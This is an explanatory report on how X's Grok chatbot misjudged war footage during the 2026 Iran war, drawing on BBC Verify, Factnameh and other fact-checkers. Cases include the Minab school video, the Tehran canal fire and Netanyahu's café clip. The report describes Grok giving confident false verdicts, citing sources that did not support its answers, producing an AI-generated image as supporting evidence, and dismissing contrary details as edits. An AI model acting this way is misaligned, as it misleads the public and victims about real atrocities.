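# Grok's failures to detect AI fakes during the 2026 Iran war

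## What is Grok on X, and why did people ask it about the Iran war?

Grok is an AI chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. It works inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owns. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, X filled with videos of explosions and burning buildings. Some were genuine but many were not, and a large number of users asked Grok which were real. Some of its answers were right, but journalists and fact-checkers documented a series of cases in which Grok said that AI-generated videos were real, or that genuine footage was fake, old or filmed in another country.

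The war began with air strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, while Israel also attacked Lebanon, and within five days the fighting had reached most of the region, according to *AI on the frontlines*, an account from the European Broadcasting Union's network of verification journalists. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by ASL19, the group behind the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, uses that date as the end of the war's first phase. Turse's *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles* (2026) reported the ceasefire's breakdown on 8 July. Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026) reported that a 60-day memorandum the US and Iran had signed in June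 ran out on 17 August with no permanent deal in sight.

### Asking Grok under a post

Users can ask Grok about a post by replying to it with the tag @grok and a question such as "Is this real?" The feature dates from March 2025, when heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* described it as new. Users can also open Grok from X's navigation bar and question it in a separate chat.

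When a user asks Grok about a post, Grok replies in the same thread, where anyone who reads the thread later can also see its verdict. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, notes that these replies often run to fewer than 450 characters. That leaves room for a yes or no and a reason or two, but not for much about how sure readers should be.

Grok's replies come from a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or symbol. X says on its help page that Grok can search public X posts and the web before answering, and that it decides whether to do so. X also warns there that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information" and encourages users to verify its answers independently.

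### The other check on X: Community Notes

X has no programme for outside fact-checking organisations to review posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, still runs one in Europe, according to *The Great Retreat* (2026), a white paper from the European fact-checkers' network EFCSN. In the United States, Meta is dropping its programme and trying X's approach, Community Notes, according to Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution*.

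X's approach is Community Notes, which lets users who have signed up as contributors add a note with context or a correction to any post. Other contributors then rate the note. According to X's help page, it appears publicly under the post if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful, so approval from one camp, however large, is not enough. X's staff cannot edit the note. According to an analysis from Brookings, the Washington research institute, an algorithm infers each contributor's point of view from their ratings of earlier notes, so contributors do not have to declare it.

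Until a note clears that bar, only other contributors can see it, as *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) illustrates with a note still waiting for ratings. Ordinary readers of the same post see no correction and can't tell that someone has written one.

The need for agreement across camps stops one side from voting its own notes through, but agreement takes time, and people in different camps tend not to agree about a war. Most notes never become visible, and EFCSN complains that those that do are often late. Brookings adds that a company with its own moderators can move them onto a crisis, whereas X cannot control how many volunteers turn up on a given day or what they choose to rate.

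Some evidence suggests that Grok was drawing people away from Community Notes well before the war. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's introduction to project participation in the program without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. The comparison cannot rule out another cause that arose at the same time. But the result fits what one would expect, since a user who wants to know about a video right away can get a reply from Grok, while a request for a note may lead to nothing.

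### What was circulating

False posts about the war were mostly either old videos or AI fakes. Summers (2026) found both when checking a batch of these posts for the Australian news agency AAP in *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict*.

An *AI-generated video* is made wholly or mostly by a generative model and shows an event that no camera recorded. One that spread widely in the first days of the war showed Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper on fire with a crowd running towards it.

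*Miscaptioned footage* is real footage that someone presents as showing another place, time or event. The EBU network describes a clip that supposedly showed the aftermath of a drone attack on the American embassy in Riyadh. The clip was from Riyadh, but it showed an earlier car accident.

Some posts did not fit neatly into either category. People also passed off video game scenes as combat footage. The official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a 72-second video in which he seemed to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. Journalists at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE established that the pictures were real and the voice was AI-generated. *The Tehran Times*, a newspaper with links to the Iranian state, shared a fabricated satellite photograph of heavy damage to the US Navy's base in Bahrain. Iran really had struck that base, and there was genuine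 video of the strikes.

The two main kinds of misleading clip need different checks. A generated video may contain visible mistakes or a hidden signal from the tool that made it. Miscaptioned footage has no flaws in the image itself, so someone has to work out where and when it was filmed. A person who asks "is this real?" could be worried about either problem.

In early March, Copeland's *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* reported that the AI-generated videos and fabricated satellite images found by BBC Verify, the BBC's verification team, had drawn hundreds of millions of views in total. The Burj Khalifa video alone accounted for tens of millions, and a fake of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts. These totals cover only the examples the team found, so the full figure must be higher. However, one person can account for several views, and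 viewers may not have believed what they saw.

On 4 March, five days into the war, Shayan Sardarizadeh, a BBC Verify journalist who posted daily threads of debunked war footage, wrote that the conflict might already have produced more viral AI-generated videos and images than any other. The EBU account quotes his remark. He spends all day looking at such material, but nobody keeps an official tally to check his judgement against.

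The closest thing to a count comes from Brookings, whose analyst searched the public Community Notes data for AI-related terms. More than 5,000 notes written since the start of the war contained one, and such notes had reached their highest level since generative AI tools became widely available. They made up 1.5% of all notes around the 2024 American election and about 7% to 8% in the two months before the analysis.

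The figures support the claim that arguments over whether something was AI-generated had become far more common on X than in 2024. But the notes cover every subject on X, not only Iran, and the rise began before the war, with surges after the Bondi Beach attack in Australia and after violence involving immigration officers in Minnesota. The search terms include "bot" and "bots", so the count would also include notes accusing an account of being automated. A note alleging that a video is AI-generated may also be wrong.

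Cheap tools are a large part of the reason there were so many AI fakes. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that work which once needed professional video production now takes minutes. Some people posted fakes to earn the money X pays creators for popular posts. Others supported a side in the war. ASL19 found that supporters of the Islamic Republic used AI-generated pictures to show Iran as strong and victorious, while its opponents used them to show the state losing control. By contrast, AI content was a small fraction of the misleading material online in the early days of the war between Israel and Hamas in 2023, according to Brookings.

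### How many people turned to Grok

The start of the war brought record usage to X. Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, announced that 1 March had been its biggest day ever for usage, and then that usage had been even higher on 2 March.

Mentions of Grok also rose. *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, from the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, reports 1.8 million mentions on 28 February, the first day of the war, about 42% above the daily average of 1.27 million. The figures come from a social media listening tool and cover all mentions of Grok, not only requests to verify something. RTÉ's journalists saw many users asking Grok to provide or check claims about the Middle East, but they did not count those requests separately. The increase is decent evidence that the war sent people to Grok, but it doesn't show how many of them wanted a video checked.

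The best figures on how often people ask Grok to fact-check posts come from before the war. The researchers Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, whose working paper Indicator summarises, counted 447,083 posts between March and September 2025 that tagged Grok to ask for a fact-check of another post. "@grok is this true?" was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on X. The researchers estimated almost 1.4 million fact-check requests when they included other ways of asking and requests to Perplexity, a second AI assistant on X. That was 7.6% of everything users asked the two assistants, or around 7,000 requests a day.

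By 11 March 2026, the daily figure was in the tens of thousands of users, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, also for Indicator. The habit seems to have grown considerably, but the two figures don't give a reliable growth rate because the earlier one is an average number of requests and the later one is a rough number of people.

On 5 March, the sixth day of the war, X's owner, Musk, told users to turn to Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post". He made no exception for war footage, and his advice is hard to reconcile with the warning on X's help page. Less than a week later, Mantzarlis said that asking Grok for fact-checks during breaking news was a particularly bad idea.

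Musk's recommendation can only be part of the reason, since the jump in mentions came five days before it. The rest is probably convenience. In the first hours of a war, people want reliable information faster than anyone can supply it. A professional fact-check may not exist yet, and any Community Note may not be visible yet. Grok is free to ask and answers in the thread the user is already reading.

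### Two ways to get it wrong

A checker who has to say whether a clip is real can make two different mistakes.

The first is a *wrongly accepted fake*, a fake clip that the checker labels as real. Suppose someone generates a video of an oil tanker exploding in Haifa harbour, where no tanker has exploded, and posts it as news. A user asks about it, and the checker identifies it as footage of last night's attack.

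The second is *wrongly rejected footage*, in which the clip is genuine but the checker labels it fake, old or from elsewhere. For example, a woman in Shiraz might film smoke rising over her street after an air strike, and the checker might identify it as a 2019 refinery fire in Texas.

In the Haifa example, people come to believe in an attack that never happened, while in the Shiraz example they disbelieve a real one and the woman who filmed it looks like a liar. The second mistake also helps anyone who wants the footage ignored. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for when people dismiss inconvenient but true material as AI-generated, and Brookings thinks it likely that this was happening during the war. Mahsa Alimardani, who researches Iran at the Oxford Internet Institute, told BBC Verify that the fakes were making it much harder to document real evidence.

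Any assessment of Grok has to look at both mistakes, accepting fake clips and rejecting real ones, because a checker can avoid either one completely by always making the other. A checker that called every clip fake would correctly reject the Haifa tanker clip, but it would also reject the real one of smoke over Shiraz.

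## Which AI-generated videos did Grok say were real?

The most widely reported case is an AI-generated video of missiles striking Tel Aviv, which BBC Verify found in more than 300 posts that were shared tens of thousands of times. Some X users asked Grok whether the video was real, and "in many cases" that the BBC's journalists saw, Grok wrongly said it was. The BBC did not say how many cases there were or how often Grok correctly called the video fake.

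### Which Tel Aviv video was it?

Several AI-generated clips of missiles hitting Tel Aviv circulated in the first week of March, and the BBC's description would fit more than one of them. In *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026*, Malashenko (2026) traced one to its origin for Lead Stories, a fact-checking site. Two linked accounts, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, had posted it on 2 March. Their captions read like a prompt, the instructions a user gives a video generator, and described a distant view of the skyline, faint sirens and a bright streak descending on the city. Both captions ended by saying that the video was "created with AI and is intended for entertainment purposes only". The next day a copy appeared on X with an Arabic caption that began "Israel is burning now" and omitted the AI disclosure.

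Malashenko also ran the clip through four AI detectors, which estimated a 79% to 98.3% likelihood that it was AI-generated. Two of them suggested that it was made with OpenAI's Sora. The clip also had visible mistakes. Smoke drifted off in oddly shaped batches within seconds, and parked cars were already deformed although nothing seemed to have hit them. Detectors can be wrong and people can disagree about whether smoke looks real, so the best evidence is the uploader's own disclaimer, which was public a day before the copy on X.

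The clip also spread outside X. Šehović (2026), in *AI Videos and Images Do Not Show Real Scenes From the War*, identified "Vids Booster" as the Facebook page that first posted it and found a copy with 38,000 views on the page of the news portal Tutinske novine. On 6 March, four days after the original upload, another Facebook page posted stills from it, claiming they showed an attack in progress.

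Two other articles describe what may be the same video or a similar one. Alphonso (2026), in *Video Of Iranian Missiles Bombarding Tel Aviv Is AI-Generated*, examined a ten-second video of smoke trails and explosions for the Indian fact-checker BOOM and found distorted cars and warped solar panels. One detector rated the video 99.3% likely to be AI-generated. The *Times of India* had already reported it as a real attack. Lax (2026), in *‘Tel Aviv Destroyed’*, wrote about a video with millions of views that fooled a former French ambassador to Israel. The British commentator Bushra Shaikh also posted it and later took it down.

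At least one clip was clearly a different video. Thompson (2026), in *Fake Video Does NOT Show Supersonic Iranian Rockets*, noticed that the waterfront in a clip of a supposed strike on the Tel Aviv marina was not Tel Aviv's. One of its skyscrapers closely resembled a hotel in Dubai.

None of these fact-checkers linked their clip to Grok's answers. The Vids Booster clip is a reasonable candidate for the BBC's video because of its subject, timing and how widely it spread, but the match is unconfirmed.

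Whichever clip it was, its caption was broadly true, because Iranian missiles were hitting Tel Aviv that week. One killed a woman in a residential block on 1 March, according to a *Times of Israel* report that Alphonso cites, and Israel's military reported more strikes on the city on 3 March. Checking the caption against the news would have confirmed the strikes, but not that the video showed one of them.

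### Did Grok cite Newsweek and Reuters?

Some accounts of the Tel Aviv case say Grok cited Newsweek and Reuters to support its answer. The technology news site TechBriefly (2026) includes this detail in its summary of the BBC's findings, but does not quote Grok's reply or link to it. The BBC's own report does not mention Newsweek or Reuters.

Grok also cited Newsweek and Reuters nine months earlier, when it said that a different AI-generated video was real, although rocks in it moved on their own. *AI Deepfake Surge Distorts Footage of Iran–Israel Conflict* (Ticong, 2025) described the clip, which showed missile trucks emerging from a mountainside and circulated during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

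Somebody probably carried this detail over from the 2025 case to the 2026 one. TechBriefly's summary has at least one other mix-up of this sort. TechBriefly attributes tens of millions of views to the Tel Aviv video, but the BBC gave that figure for the fake of the Burj Khalifa on fire. Grok may have named the same two outlets again in 2026, but there is no good evidence that it did.

AI Productivity's *Grok Falsely Verified AI-Generated War Footage as Real During Iran Conflict* goes further and says that Grok invented the reports it cited. The article is unreliable, as it also misreports one video in 300 posts as 300 separate videos. Its claim about the citations is unsupported because nobody can look up the articles Grok supposedly cited without seeing its actual reply.

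### Missiles falling like rain

Factnameh, ASL19's fact-checking service, reviewed a number of Grok's answers and published examples in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*. One is a widely shared video in which many missiles fall in a uniform pattern, like rain, and land silently.

Grok gave different wrong answers about the video depending on the language of the question. In English, it said the video was real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a specific date for the strikes. In Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza.

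The errors would have left readers with different false beliefs. Readers of the English answer would have believed that the attack in the video had happened, and that they knew when. Readers of the Arabic answer would have correctly concluded that the video did not show Iran attacking Israel, but they would probably also have believed that it showed real events in Gaza. In the terms used above, the English answer wrongly accepted a fake. The Arabic answer came close to doing so, because it treated a generated video as miscaptioned footage. The language and wording of a question can affect Grok's answer, as a later section discusses.

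Factnameh cites the pattern and the silence as evidence that the video is AI-generated. The unnaturally regular pattern is a better clue than the silence, which would not prove much by itself. The sound of an explosion two kilometres away takes about six seconds to reach the camera, and people who repost videos sometimes remove the audio.

Factnameh's clip is silent, which suggests that it is not the BBC's Tel Aviv video, in which explosions are audible, but copies of one video can have different soundtracks. *Video Purportedly Showing Iranian Missiles Striking Israel At Night Is AI Generated* (Thompson, 2026) traced another possible match, a night-time clip, to an Instagram post of 12 March. The post's caption, in Google's translation, begins "Iranian missiles rain down on central Israel". In the clip, a building in the foreground crumbles and then stands intact again, and the towers on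 either side of the explosions shift up and down relative to each other. If this is Factnameh's clip, and it first appeared on 12 March, it cannot be the BBC's, because the BBC had published its report several days earlier. But only the comparison with rain ties it to Factnameh's description, and that is a common way to describe a missile attack. Factnameh and the BBC most likely reported on different videos.

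### The cardboard Khamenei

Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father, Ali Khamenei, as supreme leader in March and did not appear in public. A video then spread that seemed to show supporters pledging allegiance to a life-size cardboard cutout of him. An X user who posted it on 10 March joked that the cutout was there because Khamenei "couldn't turn up".

Factnameh found that Grok sometimes told users this video was fabricated and sometimes treated it as real. Two people asking about it under different posts could therefore get opposite answers without knowing it.

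The best evidence against the video is the original footage. According to ASL19 (2026), the original shows people presenting a framed photo, with no cutout. The fake also has distorted text in the background, and the cutout looks unnatural in the scene. Tereszcuk (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Iranian Crowd Cheering For Cardboard Cutout*, also compared the video with the original and got a score of 73.5% from a detector. On its own, that score would leave considerable doubt.

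Some news outlets treated the cutout as real, though. Washington Free Beacon's *Iran Displays Taped-Together Cardboard Cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei* relied on the Israeli journalist Amit Segal, who reported that organisers had brought it on stage at a rally in Tehran. The Media Line's *The Cardboard Supreme Leader* also treated it as real and said it looked much cruder than the portraits the Iranian state usually produces. So a news search could have found support for either of Grok's answers.

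### A misread missile and an invented picture

Two further cases involve still images, and in neither did Grok simply say that a fake video was real.

The first example also comes from Factnameh. Accounts that support the Islamic Republic circulated an AI-generated picture of a missile ready for launch, to which someone had added the words "In memory of Epstein Island victims", a reference to the American sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. When users asked Grok to read or interpret the writing, it said the message was "Death to Israel", which does not appear in the picture.

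Here the users had asked what the writing said, and Factnameh does not report whether anyone also asked if the picture was genuine. Alex Mahadevan, director of the media literacy project MediaWise at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, advised Factnameh's readers to avoid asking "Is this real?" and to ask narrow questions about what is visible. One of his suggestions was "Read any visible text". That is sensible advice because a user can compare the answer with the picture. But Grok failed at that task here, and a user who could not read the inscription would have had no easy way to notice.

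The second case comes from Tal Hagin, an analyst of open-source intelligence (evidence from publicly available material such as posts and satellite images). Hagin was keeping a numbered list of false war images on X. Examples reproduced by Lax show that the list had reached at least 24 entries by 1 March. Number 24 was an AI-generated video that had first circulated in June 2025.

WIRED reported that Grok gave Hagin the wrong place and date for a video, then posted an AI-generated image to support its answer. The mistake about the video's place and date does not count as accepting a fake. The image is more unusual, because in the other cases Grok misjudged material that somebody else had put on X, but here it added a fake of its own, which a passing reader could easily have taken for a photograph. RTÉ also says that open-source intelligence experts pointed to instances of Grok producing AI-generated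 images of destruction. It does not name the experts, so Hagin's exchange may be one of those instances.

### Fakes that Grok identified

Grok also identified some fakes correctly. Besides its correct answers about the cardboard cutout, it gave a well-documented correct answer in April about another video of Mojtaba Khamenei. The video seemed to show him walking into a military operations room that displayed a large image of Israel's Dimona nuclear site and the site's coordinates. International Business Times UK's *The Truth About the 'Viral' Mojtaba Khamenei Nuclear Video* (2026) reported that the video had 2.6 million views.

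Under a video said to show Mojtaba Khamenei in a military operations room, Grok wrote, "Yes, it's an AI-generated video." It mentioned heavy blurring of the people in the room and cited fact-checks from Hindustan Times, Times Now and MEAWW as confirmation that Iranian state media had not released the video. Al Bawaba included the reply in *Iran posts first video of Mojtaba Khamenei inside military operations room*. The outlet was unsure whether the video was real and said an Iranian military spokesman was the first to share it.

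Grok's verdict holds up. Lead Stories' *Official Iranian Accounts Did NOT Publish Video Of Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026) found no record that Iranian state media had released the video, though its release would have been major news worldwide. The video also had unnatural lighting, blurred faces and glitches between frames, and a detector rated it 71.1% likely to be AI-generated.

According to Grok's answer, however, three outlets had already checked the video. The answer is good evidence that Grok can pass on a published fact-check, but weaker evidence that it could have spotted the fake without one, as users need it to do in the first hours after a video appears.

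Evidence can also become circular. The International Business Times article, which presents itself as a fact-check, bases its case partly on the footage being "unverified by Grok". If Grok and news articles rely on each other, a verdict can seem to have several independent sources when it has only one. The verdict was right in this instance, but a wrong one could gain support in the same way.

### How strong is the evidence?

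Much of the coverage repeats the BBC, so its volume overstates the number of independent observations. Geo News' *Fake Iran war videos amass millions of views as AI misinformation explodes*, for example, retells the Tel Aviv case and misreports 300 posts as 300 people. In *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*, Dale reported for CNN that Grok had wrongly told users that numerous AI-generated images and videos were real, some of them about this war, but his source was BBC Verify's Shayan Sardarizadeh. Mother Jones (2026) made the same general complaint about Grok without describing a particular answer. The main first-hand observations come from BBC Verify, Factnameh and Hagin.

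The reports agree with each other, and they cover different videos and at least two languages. Together they show that Grok repeatedly said AI-generated war videos were real, including one that was already in hundreds of posts.

These reports don't show how often Grok called AI-generated videos real, because none of them counts all its answers, right and wrong, about a defined set of clips. Journalists were looking for mistakes, and correct answers are rarely newsworthy. The BBC's "many cases" all concern one video, so they are little evidence of how Grok did on other fakes.

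Journalists could have written much the same articles whether Grok was wrong about AI-generated war videos 5% of the time or 60%. Suppose, for illustration, that users asked it about such videos 1,000 times a day, a small part of all the fact-checks people were requesting. At a 5% error rate, Grok would give 350 wrong answers in a week, far more than all the published examples. At 60%, it would give 4,200.

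X has not helped establish Grok's error rate. It did not respond to the BBC or RTÉ, and when Mother Jones asked for comment, a spokesperson did not immediately address the request but sent links to recent posts by the company's safety team. An outside researcher could estimate the rate by collecting every public answer Grok gave about a fixed list of clips. The list would need to include genuine clips as well as fakes, because some of Grok's most damaging answers in March were about real videos.

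## Which real footage did Grok call fake, old or from elsewhere?

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A video of the aftermath soon spread on X. Grok told some users who asked about the video that it showed a school in Pakistan after a Taliban attack in 2014, and told others that it came from Afghanistan in 2021.

Counts of the dead differ. Doctors in Minab estimated on the first evening that they had at least 108 bodies, and Iranian state media soon reported 168 deaths, according to AP (2026). The best-documented count is from a conflict research group that identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives the group's estimate of the total as 157 to 168.

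### Three answers about the school in Minab

*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), written for BOOM, collects Grok's answers about the school video. When one user asked for the precise time and place, Grok replied that the video showed the Army Public School in Peshawar, Pakistan, after the attack of 16 December 2014. Another user asked for proof, and Grok linked to a 2014 NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the video. When someone pointed this out, Grok said that the crowds, the smoke and even a silver car "all match exactly". It added that there had been no American or Israeli strike on an Iranian school.

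Grok told other users instead that the video showed the Sayed al-Shuhada school in Kabul after an attack by the Afghan branch of Islamic State in May 2021. In one of these replies, Grok said that news of a strike in Minab came only from Iranian state media. That would have justified calling the strike unconfirmed, but it is not evidence that the video came from Kabul.

Grok later said in Spanish that the footage did come from Minab and was a 100% match with that day's bombing. It gave all three answers within about a day. When users accused Grok of lying, it said it was "just updating on verification".

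A checker should change its answer when better evidence arrives, but Grok sounded as certain when it placed the footage in Peshawar as when it later placed it in Minab. A user who saw only one reply could not tell whether it was the mistaken or the corrected one.

The wrong answers also suited people who were already denying the strike. According to RTÉ, some X users were saying that it had never happened and that the footage was propaganda. Some used Grok's answer against news outlets, as a later section describes. DW's *Fact check* (2026) debunked a viral post that placed the video in Peshawar and noted that Grok had made the same mistake, but it did not establish whether the post or Grok's answer came first.

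### How journalists authenticated the video

The investigative journalist Nilo Tabrizy located the school on the day of the strike. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) describes the work step by step.

Tabrizy first looked for older copies of the video by running screenshots from several points in it through the reverse image searches of Google, Bing and Yandex. The video had first appeared on 28 February. Such a search can miss an obscure clip, but the attacks in Peshawar and Kabul received worldwide coverage, so footage of either would probably have turned up.

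The second step was geolocation, working out where someone filmed a video by matching what it shows to maps or satellite images. A source had said the school was beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard on Resalat Boulevard. Tabrizy spent about half an hour searching along that road on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap for a building whose outline and large trees matched those in the video. Meanwhile, someone on Telegram had matched the trees, building and kerb pattern to a satellite image, which confirmed the location.

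Two other researchers, Chris Osieck and Anno Nemo, found the same coordinates. New Lines Magazine calls the three results independent, which is slightly generous because the Telegram post helped Tabrizy finish the search, but anyone can repeat the match. BBC journalists also verified clips of the explosion, and DW judged the aftermath footage authentic.

To do this, someone had to compare the video with a particular street, but they needed no special equipment. Grok's replies about Peshawar and Kabul cite no such comparison.

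### The graves

On 2 March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of newly dug graves and said they were for the girls killed at the school. Grok told users who asked about the photograph that the graves were in Jakarta, Indonesia. It gave different explanations in other replies, according to Factnameh.

The Guardian asked both Grok and Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about the photograph and found that sources cited for the answers did not support them. A made-up or irrelevant source is worse than none, because most readers will take a named source as a sign that somebody has checked the claim.

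Shashank Shekhar Jha, an Indian lawyer and political influencer, also said the photograph showed "Indonesia during Covid", in a reply to a politician who had shared it. The reply had more than 600,000 views by the time the Indian fact-checking site Alt News examined it. It is not known whether Jha got the idea from Grok.

Alt News traced the photograph to Araghchi's post and found that Reuters had published it on 2 March, with a caption placing it in Minab. Reuters credited the picture to an Iranian government media office and a news agency, so the caption is weaker evidence than it may seem. Alt News found better evidence by matching another picture of the same burial site, posted by Iran's embassy in India, to Minab's cemetery on Google Maps. The match doesn't show who is buried there, and the best evidence for that is the list of names that Airwars compiled.

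### Burning canals in Tehran

After Israeli strikes on north-west Tehran in March, a video showed lines of flame running along the drainage canals beside a city boulevard. Grok told users it was footage of the Skirball Fire, a 2017 wildfire beside the I-405 freeway in Los Angeles.

Users challenged this answer. Some added Community Notes to Grok's reply, and others posted footage of the 2017 fire so that Grok could compare the two. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, then told Grok to "revise your understanding based on the Community Note". Grok replied that it had checked its sources again and wrote, "Real events yes, this video no." It now accepted that strikes had set Tehran oil depots on fire, but it still said the video was from Los Angeles.

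Grok's reply to Bier also mentioned the Persian signs in the video but described them as edited. Such signs are strong evidence that a road is in Iran rather than California. If a checker can dismiss any conflicting detail as an edit, nothing in the footage can count against its answer.

RTÉ, which reported the exchange, calls the video real but does not explain how anyone authenticated it. The signs are strong evidence against Los Angeles, but they don't establish the street or the date, so this case is less well documented than the Minab case.

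RTÉ describes another video from Tehran, which Grok placed in Italy because it "clearly shows Italian tricolor flags". Iran's flag has the same three colours as Italy's, but in horizontal stripes instead of vertical ones. Grok may have mistaken Iranian flags in the video for Italian ones.

### One fire, two opposite mistakes

On 8 March, a fire destroyed a building next to Glasgow Central Station in Scotland. A Turkish-language account on X posted a video of it with a caption about "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. When a user asked Grok what it thought, it agreed with the caption and said the scene was consistent with reports of falling missile debris. It later said the video showed a 2024 fire in a Tel Aviv home, dropping the link to the war but still naming the wrong city.

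Another user asked whether a photograph of the Glasgow fire was real. Grok said repeatedly that it was AI-generated.

Both the video and the photograph were genuine. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, matched the video to one from Vyro Media that the BBC had also used (*Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026). It geolocated the photograph to a street near the station and matched its details to other images of the fire. Grok later apologised and said it had misidentified the video.

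Grok rejected the photograph but accepted the caption on the video, so it is hard to explain both mistakes by a general tendency to accept too much or too little. A user could not have corrected for them by assuming either tendency.

The video was real, so a checker asked only whether it was real could truthfully have said yes and still left the user believing that a missile had set fire to Tel Aviv.

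Factnameh also found that Grok misidentified a video that supporters of the Islamic Republic shared as proof of Iranian strikes on Israel. The footage came from an earlier Israeli strike on Gaza, but Grok said it was recent footage from Tehran. Factnameh does not explain how it traced the footage to Gaza.

### Netanyahu's fingers and coffee

In mid-March, Iranian state media and pro-government accounts spread rumours that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead. He gave a televised address on 12 March, and people who believed the rumours pointed to a frame in which he seemed to have six fingers on one hand. Extra fingers were a common flaw in older AI-generated pictures, so they concluded that his office was using a fake to hide his death.

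Grok correctly rejected the claim that Netanyahu had six fingers. It told users that he had five, that shadows, the angle of the hand and the fleshy edge of the palm created the apparent sixth, and that official footage showed a normal hand. Free Press Journal's *Israeli PM Benjamin Netanyahu Debunks Death Rumours, Sips Coffee, Shows 5 Fingers* (2026) includes the reply. Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article, *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip*, also concluded that low-quality copies had distorted the light on his hand and that five fingers are visible in better ones.

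Netanyahu answered the rumours on 15 March with a video in which he ordered coffee in a café and held up his hands to the camera. Grok told some users that the video was a deepfake (AI-generated or AI-altered footage of a person). It cited "static coffee levels, unnatural lip sync, and casual talk of ops" as evidence. It gave other users contradictory answers.

The evidence that the video was authentic is good. The café, in the hills outside Jerusalem, posted its own pictures and videos of the visit. Reuters verified the location and the date, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1495*. Some people claimed a receipt in the video was from 2024, but Tal Hagin, the open-source analyst, told Euronews that higher-quality copies clearly show the date as 2026.

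Hagin also argued that, if the video were fake, it would have to come from the most advanced AI model ever made. This argument is weaker than the others because it will lose force as video generators improve, whereas the café's own pictures will remain just as good as evidence.

Two days later, Netanyahu posted a video of a meeting with Mike Huckabee, the American ambassador to Israel, in which the two joked about the rumours. In a reply to one user, Grok called the video "satirical AI-generated content, not a real meeting clip" and described the dialogue as fabricated. In a reply to another, it called the video "authentic, real-world footage", citing natural walking, consistent shadows and lip movements that matched the speech. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, quotes both replies.

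Huckabee himself replied to Grok, "I should know. I was there." As an ambassador, he is not a neutral witness to a video meant to help an ally, but he was one of only two people shown talking in it, and his public statement would have been easy to disprove if he had been elsewhere that day.

Grok rejected the six-finger claim about Netanyahu and, in some replies, accepted the later videos as real, so neither hostility towards him nor credulity about the rumours explains its answers. It listed visual details both when it wrongly called the café video fake and when it correctly called the Huckabee video real. Both lists would have sounded equally expert to somebody who could not check them.

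### The same mistake in Gaza in 2025

Journalists had documented this kind of error before the war. In July 2025, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a girl pleading for food in Gaza. Grok told users that the photograph showed a girl from the Yazidi minority fleeing Islamic State in 2014. In one reply, Grok named a Reuters photographer, Rodi Said, and gave an exact date.

Dirga (2025) checked Grok's claims about the photo for AAP in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*. Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press took the picture on 26 July 2025, and the agency's library held other photos of the girl from the same sequence. Rodi Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of about the same age with similar features, but none of his pictures matched the one from Gaza.

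Grok had wrongly linked the photograph to a real photographer and a real event, which made the answer more convincing than an invented one would have been. After users objected, Grok correctly credited Hana on 28 July. The next day it told somebody else that the girl was Yazidi, so the correction evidently did not carry over to other conversations.

In August 2025, Grok misidentified a photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza City, as one of a child in Yemen in 2018. Omar al-Qattaa took the photograph for the news agency AFP. People publicly accused a French member of parliament of spreading disinformation by sharing it, RTÉ reports.

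Grok made the same kind of mistake about Minab as it had about Gaza. It confused one bombed school with two other attacked schools, much as it had confused a hungry girl with a displaced one. By the time of the war in Iran, X had had at least seven months to notice the problem.

### Do these cases show a liar's dividend?

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 for the dismissal of true material as AI-generated.

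The size of the dividend depends on how common fakes are. Suppose that one war video in a hundred is AI-generated. Someone who calls a video AI-generated without giving a reason is then very likely to be wrong, and most people will ignore them. If half of all war videos are AI-generated, the same claim has an even chance of being right, and it is more credible only because other people have posted fakes.

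*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, applies the idea to Iran. One of its main examples is the photograph of the Minab graves, which some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora labelled AI-generated soon after Araghchi posted it. The Iranian state had spent decades calling evidence of its own violence a foreign fabrication, and its opponents were now dismissing evidence that the state wanted people to see. As a result, the bereaved families had to prove that their children were dead.

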